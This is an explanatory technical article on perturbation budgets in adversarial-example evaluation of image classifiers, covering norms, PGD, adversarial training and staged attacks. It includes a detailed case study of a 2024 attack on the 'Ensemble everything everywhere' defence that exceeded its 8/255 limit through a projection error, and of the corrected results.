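# Attack budgets in adversarial robustness tests: what happens when the starting attack is stronger than the defence was built to withstand

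## Budgets, robust accuracy and what a defence is trained for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a photograph that an image classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier now gives it another label, although a person sees little or no difference. Researchers have proposed many defences, which they test by attacking a set of test images and reporting robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. Robust accuracy means little without a limit on how far the attack may change each image, since an attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Some strong attacks run in several stages and start with a larger budget than the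 defence was built for, which makes it unclear whether their successes count against the defence.

### The threat model and the size of a change

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and may do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call an attack targeted if it must cause one particular error, such as labelling a cat as a dog, and untargeted if any error is enough. In the white-box setting the attacker knows the model's internals, while in the black-box setting the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gilmer and colleagues also ask which inputs the attacker may submit and whether the attacker chooses the starting image. In most tests of defences, the attacker has white-box access, receives a test image x with its correct label y, and may submit any x + δ as long as the change δ is no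 larger than ε.

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If an attacker changes three pixel values by 3, −4 and 0, the l∞ size is 4, the l2 size is 5 and the l1 size is 7. An l∞ budget therefore allows a small change to every pixel value, while an l1 budget allows large changes to a few. Neither l∞ nor l2 is a perfect model of human perception, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but each gives the attacker an exact rule.

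The most common budget in the field is ε = 8/255 in the l∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses this budget to rank models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph holds 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If an attack moves all of them by the full eight levels, the l2 size of the change is 1.74. The value of ε therefore doesn't specify a budget unless the norm is also given. A budget of 0.5 is modest for CIFAR-10 in l2, but in l∞ it is enough to turn any image a uniform grey. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov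 and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attack with an l∞ budget above one half can fool every classifier this way.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for a harmful δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here L is the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each pixel value would raise the loss, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest input within the budget. For an l∞ budget, projection just clips each pixel's total change, as *CARTL* (2021) describes:

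Π(z) = x⁰ + clip(z − x⁰, −ε, ε)

Suppose a pixel's value is 100 in the original image, the budget is eight levels, and the attack has already raised the value to 107. A step of two levels would take it to 109, so the projection brings it back to 108. A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. The budget limits the change from the original image, which is x⁰ in the formula. If the code limited the change from the previous step instead, no step of two levels would exceed the budget, and after twenty steps the pixel could be forty levels from its original value.

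*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives a small example on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale pictures of clothing. The attack began at a random point within the budget and took 20 steps of a quarter of ε each. Durgule ran it three times per image and counted the network's worst result. An undefended network that classified 91.61% of the clean test images correctly got none of the 10,000 right under attack.

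### Robust accuracy in a case that can be solved exactly

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) calls a model ε-robust on an input if no change of size ε or less alters its prediction. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and on which it is ε-robust. An attack cannot establish this share for a neural network, because it tries only some of the allowed changes and may miss a harmful one. The accuracy it measures is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack lowers that bound. The bound holds only if every altered input lies within ε; otherwise, the measured accuracy can fall below the true one.

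A linear classifier shows both halves of this, because its worst case has a formula. Let the classifier answer +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x + b, and let the margin of an input be m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is correct. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ. Under an l∞ budget the attacker does most damage by moving every pixel the full ε in the harmful direction, and this lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The answer cannot change as long as

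ε < m / ‖w‖₁

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove this for a linear classifier applied to a linear projection of the input, which includes the plain case here. They also prove the l2 version, with ‖w‖₂ in place of ‖w‖₁.

A linear classifier with weights 3, −2 and 1 has ‖w‖₁ = 6, so an input with margin 54/255 withstands l∞ changes smaller than 9/255. A budget of 8/255 can lower the margin by at most 48/255, so the input stays correctly classified. A budget of 16/255 can lower it by 96/255, which is enough to misclassify the input.

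Suppose a classifier is tested on five inputs that withstand changes of up to 3, 6, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. At ε = 8/255, the last three survive, so robust accuracy is 60%. For the same classifier, robust accuracy is 20% at 16/255, where only the last input survives, and 0% at 24/255. An evaluator who reported the 20% as the result for 8/255 would understate robust accuracy at that budget by two thirds.

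*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) shows that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve of accuracy against ε. If the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the accuracy curve can change too. The paper constructs points that all lie at l2 distance 1 from a parabola but at varying l1 and l∞ distances, so they all fail at the same l2 budget but at different l∞ budgets.

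### What training at one budget promises

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. Instead of minimising the loss on clean images, the developer minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image. Mądry and colleagues write it as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. In practice PGD approximates the inner maximum at every training step, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. The ε in this formula, or the one that a defence's authors claim for it, is the defence's stated budget.

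If the inner maximum is small for an image, no change within ε can fool the model on it. The formula does not include changes larger than ε, so training does not directly optimise how the model handles them, and the guarantee stops at ε. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) states that the guarantee for its own training method covers only the radius used in training, and leaves open whether any method could train at a small ε and guarantee a larger one.

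Some robustness usually still carries over to attacks beyond the training budget, but how much varies a good deal. This variation appears in the figures for 20-step PGD at the training budget and at twice that budget, which come from Durgule and from MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library with published test results.

| Data and training ε (l∞) | Clean accuracy | At the training ε | At twice the training ε | Source |
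|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% | Durgule |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.03% | 53.49% | 18.13% | MadryLab |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.58% | 13.13% | MadryLab |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 47.91% | 19.63% | 5.00% | MadryLab |

The CIFAR-10 model keeps about a third of its robust accuracy and the Fashion-MNIST model about a ninth. Mądry and colleagues found a similar contrast, with the accuracy of their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, dropping sharply just past its training budget of 0.3. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) calls such a drop a "robustness cliff". The paper tries to soften the drop by training over a range of budgets. The attack starts with a small ε and multiplies ε by a fixed factor until it finds an adversarial example or reaches a ceiling.

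Training at a larger ε can lower accuracy both on clean images and under small attacks. In MadryLab's l2 results for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from 92.77% to 81.62% as the training budget rises from 0.25 to 1.0. At a test budget of 0.25, the model trained at 1.0 has an accuracy of 75.53%, compared with 81.21% for the model trained at 0.25. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), the training loss did not decrease at large budgets with any architecture or optimiser the researchers tried. It did decrease when they started from a network already trained at a smaller ε, which let them increase ε from 8/255 to 32/255 on CIFAR-10. A stated budget is therefore a design decision that involves tradeoffs, and an attack at twice that budget tests for robustness that the developer did not train the model to have.

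### Why attacks run in stages

Gradient ascent is a local search, so it can stall where the loss is flat or jagged. Some defences make this worse through gradient masking, in which their gradients fail to lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples. Evaluators respond by chaining attacks. One stage moves the input to a point where the model is wrong or unsure, and the next starts from that output and improves on it, perhaps with another loss or smaller steps. The first stage may also use an ε larger than the defence's stated budget, called the starting budget, so that the search can get past areas where it would stall if confined to the smaller ε.

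An attack can start with a budget larger than the stated one, as long as the final input lies within the stated budget. In the five-input example, an attack with a starting budget of 16/255 flips four of the five answers. If the evaluator then clips the changes to 8/255, the inputs with limits of 9 and 12 return to the correct side and the accuracy is 60% again, which is the correct figure. Clipping is enough there because the worst change for a linear classifier points in the same direction at every budget. In a deep network, the clipped input may not be the worst one within the smaller budget, or even be misclassified, so the evaluator runs more PGD steps from it at the stated ε.

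An attack can exceed its budget if it leaves out the projection, or if it measures each stage's change from the output of the previous stage. In the second case, two stages of 8/255 can add up to 16/255 while each appears to stay within the limit. A 2024 attack on a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" exceeded its limit because its changes accumulated.

The perturbation budget is separate from the compute budget, which is the number of steps, restarts or queries an attack may use. A larger compute budget makes the search more thorough without changing the set of allowed inputs. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with 40 PGD steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Both figures are valid, but the lower one is closer to the model's true robust accuracy. Changing the attack can also lower measured accuracy, even when adding steps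 barely does. At ε = 8/255, MadryLab's CIFAR-10 model scored 53.49% under 20 steps of PGD and 53.29% under 100. RobustBench lists what appears to be the same model (the architecture and clean accuracy match) at 49.25% for the same ε under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a version of PGD with an automatic step size.

Weak attacks can also make a large ε look harmless. *RobustBlack* (2024) varied the two budgets separately for black-box attacks and reports that adversarially trained models did not collapse even at much larger ε. White-box PGD at twice the training budget, as in the table above, does far more damage.

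### Three senses of "recognisable"

Critics of an attack sometimes object that its outputs are recognisable. This can mean that a person would notice the image has been altered, that the image now shows a different class, so a person would no longer label it y, or that a detector (a program that screens inputs before or alongside the classifier) flags it.

An input can be visibly altered and still have the same correct label. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match past an automated copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate obvious cropping as long as it is still the same match. Because the content is intact, the filter makes a real error when it lets the video through. If a change makes an image show a different class, the original label y is no longer correct, and a model that predicts something else may not be wrong. Detectors flag inputs based on the statistics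 they use, which need not match what people notice.

*Adversarial Training* (2019) observes that attacks with larger budgets succeed more often but are easier for a program or a person to detect. However, ε alone does not determine any of these outcomes. Changing a single pixel by nine levels exceeds an l∞ budget of 8/255, but the image will look untouched to almost anyone. How evaluators should choose ε to account for human perception is a separate question from whether an attack stayed within the ε they chose.

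### When accuracy falls to zero

Very low robust accuracy is normal for an undefended model and does not by itself show that an attack broke the rules. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Some published defences have also fallen to zero or close to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for thirteen defences, each under the threat model claimed for that defence. One defence replaced a standard component of the network with a discontinuous function, which made the gradients useless to an attacker. The team estimated smoothed gradients from 20,000 small variations of the input, ran 100 steps of PGD, and reduced the accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. Another defence, which used the pattern of the classifier's scores to detect adversarial examples,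 fell to 0% at 8/255.

High accuracy should sometimes worry an evaluator. One of the thirteen papers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a tell-tale sign of gradient masking, and their own attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. An evaluator cannot determine from accuracy alone whether an attack stayed within its budget. Checking this requires subtracting each original image from its final altered version and confirming that the norm of the difference is at most ε.

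## A staged attack that exceeded its limit: the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) claimed that their defence had robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with a hundred classes, both for an l∞ budget of 8/255. In November 2024, an attack that ran in several stages appeared, and the attackers reported that it left the defence with almost no robust accuracy. However, the later stages had moved some pixel values by more than ten times the budget, an error that comparing the final images with the originals would have caught. After fixing the error, the attackers measured robust accuracies of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, which are clearly above zero but far below the original claims.

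### How the defence works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted a classifier that would agree with human judgment even under attack. Human eyes make constant small movements, and their resolution drops away from the centre of vision, so a person sees many slightly different versions of the same object, while a standard classifier gets one fixed grid of pixel values. The defence therefore turns each 32 × 32 photograph into four versions, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It scales them to the same size and feeds them to the network together, as twelve colour channels instead of the usual three. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and colour. In most experiments the network was ResNet152, a standard image classifier already trained on the large ImageNet collection. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained it further on these stacks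 of images.

The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers, whereas normally only the last layer's output determines the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer, so that every layer produces its own class scores. They then attacked the network's final answer at 8/255. The classifiers on the last few layers gave wrong answers, but those on earlier layers mostly still gave the correct class. When they attacked an early or middle layer instead, accuracy at that layer fell to zero, while layers further away lost much less.

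Combining the layers should therefore make an attack harder, because one change to the image has to fool many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call such a combination a self-ensemble. Their experiment doesn't show how much harder the attack becomes, because each of these attacks targeted only one layer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose combining the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, because one badly fooled layer can determine the result if the scores are averaged. They take the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a single extreme bid has limited influence. To see how CrossMax works, suppose three predictors score a picture of a dog, and an attacker has fooled predictor A into giving "car" a very high score.

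| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| Predictor B | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Predictor C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3.7 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −3 | −2 |

CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. A's scores become −28, 0 and −29, B's become 0, −4 and −3, and C's become 0, −3 and −1. It then subtracts the highest of these new scores for each class from all of that class's scores. The highest is already 0 for dog and car, so their scores don't change. It is −1 for cat, so all three cat scores rise by 1. Finally, CrossMax takes the median score for each class, and dog wins, whereas the average would have given car. The attacker has to affect a second predictor to change the CrossMax answer.

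When the predictors are layers of one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the third-highest score for each class instead of the median. They also found that the order of the two subtractions matters. In a test at 4/255, CrossMax kept 22% robust accuracy with the subtractions in the order described here, 0% with the reverse order and 4% with neither subtraction.

### What the defence's authors claimed

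Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. Their results at 8/255 without adversarial training show how much each part of the defence appeared to contribute.

| Data and version | Test images | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Lowest accuracy listed for a single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, multi-resolution input only | 128 | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
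| CIFAR-10, one self-ensemble | 128 | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles combined | 128 | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100, multi-resolution input only | 128 | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100, one self-ensemble | 512 | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles combined | 512 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

At the time, the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, both using adversarial training. A defence that matched or beat them without adversarial training would have been a major result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 78% and 51% after adding light adversarial training to their defence. They presented the work as a poster at an adversarial machine learning workshop at NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's main conferences.

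The models in the table have no training ε, because their training didn't include attacks. Their stated budget of 8/255 is the level at which Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robustness. An attack at 8/255 is still a fair test, because it tests that claim directly.

The figures in the table are somewhat uncertain even before anyone designs a new attack, because the test used only 128 images. A figure of 71.88% means 92 images, with a margin of sampling error of about eight percentage points either way. That margin is wider than the gap between the defence and the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with or without the light adversarial training.

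The last column is also lower than the reported robust accuracy, which would normally be impossible. An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack, so the overall figure can't be higher than the figure for any one attack. The defence's randomness probably explains the difference. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe robust accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images go back into the network, and an image that fooled the network once may get the correct label on the next run because the noise is different. The lower figures are more informative about an attacker who can submit the same image several times and needs only one success.

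Fort and Lakshminarayanan also believed in the defence because, when they used gradients to change an image towards a chosen class, the changes often looked like that class to a person. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce what looks like noise. They proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people. They also took the results of a further test as evidence that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients by accident.

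### Gradient masking and the stages of the attack

The attackers concluded the opposite. They found severe gradient masking and traced it to the defence's randomness and to the way it combines predictions.

Because of the random noise and shifts, the gradient at the same image differs from one run to the next. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so wherever the random variation is larger than the underlying value, the direction of the step is close to a coin toss. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws r₁ to rₘ before taking a step:

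g = (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y; rᵢ)

The random part of this average is inversely proportional to the square root of m. With 100 draws, it's a tenth as large as with one, but every step takes 100 times as much computation.

CrossMax causes a different problem, because the score for each class comes mainly from one predictor at a time. In the dog example, the final score for car is −3 and comes from predictor C. Slightly increasing B's score for car doesn't change the final score, so the gradient of the final score contains no information about how to fool B. With dozens of layers, the layer that supplies the score can change from one step to the next, and the gradient changes abruptly with it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker and count it as a strength of the defence. It does make the search harder for PGD, but if the budget still contains inputs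 that the classifier gets wrong, an attacker with a better search will find them.

The attackers therefore built an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence. According to Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, they tested a demonstration version of the defence from a public notebook. They took its robust accuracy before their attack to be 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The November 2024 version of the attack gave these results:

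| Stage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Same figures in the corrected version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% | Yes |
| Transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 19.8% | 12.5% | No |
| Restarts | 3.5% | 0.3% | No |

Plain PGD did only moderate damage. A transfer attack, which finds a harmful change on an easier-to-attack substitute model and applies it to the defence, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.6%, over 21 points lower than PGD did. An attack that follows the defence's own gradients should normally do at least as well as one that relies on a substitute, so a gap this large is a sign of gradient masking. Averaging over the randomness lowered accuracy by another five points on CIFAR-10 and almost three on CIFAR-100.

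By this point, the defence's robust accuracy was already less than half of what it had been when the attackers started. These figures are unchanged in the corrected version, so the error must lie in the later stages. Fine-tuning further optimised the changes the attack had already found, and the restarts repeated this for up to 20 rounds. Over these two stages, measured accuracy fell from 27.5% to 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.5% to 0.3% on CIFAR-100.

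### How the limit moved with each round

Restarts are usually independent of each other. Each one begins at a new random point near the original image, and the evaluator keeps the most harmful result. In this attack, each round started from the output of the previous one. That is a legitimate way to search, provided that the limit stays fixed around the original image. Let zₖ be the image after round k, and x⁰ the original. The attack should have satisfied this condition in every round:

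‖zₖ − x⁰‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The code enforced this one instead:

‖zₖ − zₖ₋₁‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The PGD code itself was correct. Fort shows that it took an input image and, after every step, clipped the total change from that image to 8/255. The error was in the surrounding loop, which passed in the previous round's output as though it were the original image. After the first round, PGD needs one image to start from and the original image to measure the change against, but the loop used the previous output for both.

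If each round can add 8/255, n rounds can add up to n × 8/255. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the attack pushes it upwards in every round. If the limit is measured from the original image, the pixel can never exceed 108. With the error, it can reach 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 180 in the tenth. Fort reproduced the attack and measured the largest change to any pixel value in the first four rounds. The results closely follow this pattern.

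| Round | Pixel value with the error | Pixel value with correct projection | Largest possible change with the error | Largest change Fort measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 8/255 | about 8/255 |
| 2 | 116 | 108 | 16/255 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 124 | 108 | 24/255 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 132 | 108 | 32/255 | 30.54/255 |
| 10 | 180 | 108 | 80/255 | |
| 20 | 255 | 108 | 160/255 | |

The measurements fall slightly short of the maximum because an image reaches it only if the attack moves the same pixel by the full eight levels, in the same direction, in every round. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, which limits the total change. The example pixel would reach 260 after 20 rounds, so it stops at 255. A pixel can change by the full 160 levels only if it starts at 95 or below and rises, or starts at 160 or above and falls.

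Fort gives two figures for how far the attack exceeded its limit. The first, a factor of more than ten, comes from an image that the attackers' code produced, in which the largest change was 83/255. Each round adds at most 8/255, so that image must have gone through at least eleven rounds. The second, a factor of 20, is the most that the error could produce with the attack's default of 20 rounds, which gives 160/255. A typical image may have changed by less.

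Either amount is far too large for a test at 8/255. MadryLab's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model lost about two thirds of its robust accuracy when the budget doubled, and the faulty attack had doubled its limit by the second round. By the sixteenth round the limit had reached 128/255, enough to turn every image the same grey. The near-zero results therefore provide almost no evidence of how the defence performs at 8/255.

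### How Fort found the error

Fort first tried to reproduce the attack with separate code that tracked the size of the change, but the results did not match the attackers'. Fort then examined the attackers' code, in a private repository, and found that the changes were accumulating from round to round. The attack's first author agreed by email on 10 December 2024, and the senior author publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. Fort published the note on 22 January 2025, and the attackers released a corrected version of their work in February.

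Looking at the images could also have raised suspicion, but it is less reliable than measuring the changes. The noise is obvious in the example at 83/255, while a change of 8/255 to the same picture is subtle. After the second round, the change is 16/255, already twice the limit, yet a person who isn't comparing the image with the original may well not notice anything wrong. Some valid attacks on this defence also produce visible patterns, because changes that fool it tend to resemble the target class, so an evaluator who had read about this might expect the images to look altered.

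The size of the change was correct within each call to PGD, so testing that function alone would not have revealed the error. The falling accuracy did not stand out either, because successive stages of an adaptive attack are supposed to lower it, and Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of other defences to about zero with valid attacks.

### The corrected results

In the corrected version, the attackers measured every change from the original image. Their best combined attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Part of the attack used APGD, the version of PGD with an automatic step size, starting with a larger radius and then bringing the images back within 8/255.

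| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy before the attack | 62% | 48% |
| November 2024 attack, with the error | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| February 2025 attack, within 8/255 | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The corrected figures come from 100 test images, so the margin of error is about six points either way on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. These margins are too wide to tell whether the defence is more robust on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. They don't affect the main result, because 10.9% and 13.6% both differ from the starting figures by many times the margin of error.

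On CIFAR-10, the corrected attack reduced accuracy below the 19.8% left by the fine-tuning stage of the original attack. The attackers therefore hadn't needed to exceed the 8/255 limit to reach 19.8%, since a better search within the limit would have been enough. On CIFAR-100, the faulty fine-tuning stage had reduced accuracy to 12.5%, about the same as the corrected attack.

### A separate test of the defence

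Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zürich, first rebuilt the same defence from the published description, then switched to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's code when it became available. The code contained improvements that the paper did not mention, such as shuffling the order of the resolutions during training. Jabary tried all eight combinations of three training techniques: the random noise and shifts, the shuffling, and light adversarial training. Shuffling alone made the model less robust, but the three together consistently gave the best results. The later experiments used either all three or none.

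On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack reduced accuracy to about 25%, while PGD brought it close to zero. Without the three training techniques, accuracy could fall nearly to zero when PGD targeted the last layer or the intermediate layers, whereas models with all three lost only a little. Jabary concluded that the architecture is not enough for state-of-the-art robustness without adversarial training. This is consistent with the results of the corrected attack, which was also run on a version without adversarial training. However, Jabary's later experiments switched all three techniques on or off together, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from adversarial training.

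Attacks on the combined output of the layers were generally ineffective in Jabary's tests. This could be because combining the layers makes the model more robust or because it masks the gradients, and the attackers found that the combination rule does cause gradient masking. To distinguish the two explanations, Jabary would have needed an attack that avoids the masked gradients, such as a transfer attack or one that averages over the randomness.

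The thesis is useful as a second set of experiments, but it can't confirm the figures of 10.9% and 13.6%. Jabary trained the models differently and tested only CIFAR-10, because the defence needs graphics processors with at least 80 GB of memory. Jabary also warns readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The work was not completely independent of the attackers, since one of them advised Jabary on the choice of attacks. The thesis is dated 1 January 2025, before the corrected attack appeared.

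### What remains of the original claims

Fort is right that the near-zero results were invalid. They came from changes well outside the stated budget, and the attackers have withdrawn them. Fort also concludes that the defence keeps a meaningful amount of robustness under attacks that stay within 8/255, citing a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That figure is for a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of a ResNet152 network, whereas the attackers tested the simpler demonstration version. It therefore doesn't contradict their 13.6%, since the difference could come from the model, the attack or both.

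Still, 20% is less than half of the robust accuracy that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed on CIFAR-100, so the original claims would be wrong even if Fort's preliminary result were exactly right. The corrected attack removed about 82% of the starting robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. The remaining robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less than a quarter of the AutoAttack score that RobustBench lists for what appears to be MadryLab's adversarially trained model.

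Correcting the error also doesn't prove that the remaining robustness is real, since even a valid attack gives only an upper bound. Removing the faulty results raised that bound on CIFAR-10 from a false 3.5% to 27.5%, the lowest figure from the stages that had stayed within the limit. The corrected attack then lowered it to 10.9%. A stronger attack could lower both this figure and Fort's figure of more than 20%. Because this defence masks gradients, there is more reason than usual to expect a better search to find more adversarial examples.

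The attackers did not test the version for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported their highest robust accuracies, about 78% and 51%, which used three self-ensembles with light adversarial training. Jabary's results suggest that this version would be harder to break. To show that its robustness comes from the new architecture, though, Fort and Lakshminarayanan would have to compare it with an ordinary network given the same adversarial training, attacking both with methods that get around gradient masking.

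Fort also objects to the remaining errors because people sometimes made the same mistakes when they looked at the attacked images. This objection concerns whether 8/255 is a suitable budget, and it applies even to attacks that respect the limit.

### Checking the saved images with a separate script

To avoid repeating the error, the attackers now save the final images and compare them with the originals in a separate script, because a check within the attack can share the attack's mistake. If the PGD function had measured its own changes, it would have compared each image with the output of the previous round and found a maximum change of 8/255 every time. A script that loads the original images directly from the dataset would have accepted the first round of images from Fort's reproduction and rejected the second, where the largest change was 15.8/255.

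The comparison takes only a few lines of code, but the script has to load both sets of images in the same order and on the same scale (0 to 1 or 0 to 255). It should also allow for tiny rounding errors, since computers don't store fractions such as 8/255 exactly. Saving the images as whole colour levels avoids these errors, because the limit is then a difference of eight levels per value. Rounding to whole levels can't take a valid image over that limit, but it can undo a very fine change that had fooled the classifier, so the evaluator should measure accuracy on the saved images. Because this defence is randomised, it also makes sense to classify each image several times.

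Finally, the evaluator must decide how to count images that fail the check. Suppose an attack on 100 images fools the classifier on 90, but 30 of those 90 changes are too large. Counting all 90 as successes gives a robust accuracy of 10%, which is too low to be a valid bound. Discarding the 30 images gives 10 out of 70, or about 14%, which is also misleading because the images on which the attack exceeded the limit are likely to be the ones the defence handles best. Counting the 30 as failed attacks gives 40%, which is a valid upper bound but perhaps a loose one. The evaluator can then tighten it by projecting the 30 images back to 8/255 and continuing the attack.

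## Attacks that start outside the budget and return: l1-APGD and image segmentation

Part of the corrected attack on the ensemble defence began with changes of up to 24/255, three times the budget. Its results were still valid, because it ended within 8/255. A single misclassified input within ε of the original disproves robustness at ε, wherever the search began. An attack succeeds if its final input x̂ satisfies two conditions:

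‖x̂ − x⁰‖ ≤ ε and f(x̂) ≠ y

Here f(x̂) is the class the model predicts. Neither condition applies to the inputs the attack tries along the way. The attack can start from random noise, an unrelated photograph or a change learned in advance for a larger budget. In a white-box test, the attacker runs the search on a private copy of the model, so nobody else sees the intermediate inputs.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) proposed improving l1 attacks by starting them with a larger radius. Researchers later applied the idea to image segmentation and to the ensemble defence. The benefit varies a good deal between these cases, probably because the search is difficult for different reasons in each.

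### The l1 budget and the range of pixel values

The method builds on APGD, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced for l∞ and l2 budgets. The paper reports that the loss in ordinary PGD stops improving after a few iterations, so running more of them achieves little. APGD starts with large steps to cover the allowed set quickly, then shortens them to refine the best input it has found.

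For l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use ε = 12, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An attack could use this whole budget by changing twelve colour values from 0 to 1, or by changing all 3,072 values by about 1/255 each.

An l1 attack usually does more damage by concentrating its budget on a few pixel values, but each value must stay between 0 and 1. Earlier l1 versions of PGD first projected the input onto the l1 ball (the set of all inputs within the l1 budget) and then clipped it to the pixel range. This never exceeds the budget, but it can leave part of the budget unused.

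Suppose two pixel values are both 0.5 in the original image, the l1 budget is 0.8, and a gradient step takes them to 1.5 and 0.9. The changes are 1.0 and 0.4, which together exceed the budget by 0.6. Projection onto the l1 ball subtracts the same amount from each change, here 0.3, and gives 1.2 and 0.6. Clipping to the maximum pixel value then lowers 1.2 to 1.0, so the total change is only 0.6. The nearest input that satisfies both limits is 1.0 and 0.8, with a total change of exactly 0.8. Croce and Hein show how to compute this exact projection in about the same time as the l1 projection. Using it improved almost every attack they tried, including the older ones.

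They also vary how many values the attack changes at each step. The first steps change a fifth of all values, about 614 of the 3,072. Every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets this number based on how many values differ from the original in the best input so far, and the steps gradually change fewer values. Croce and Hein call the resulting attack l1-APGD. In its basic form, it tries only inputs within ε.

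### Three radii in one attack

The second form, multi-ε l1-APGD, divides the iterations into three phases. The first 30% use a radius of 3ε, the next 30% use 2ε, and the last 40% use ε. With ε = 12 and 100 iterations, the phases are:

| Iterations | Radius | Multiple of the budget | Do these inputs count as results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 36 | 3ε | No |
| 30–59 | 24 | 2ε | No |
| 60–99 | 12 | ε | Yes |

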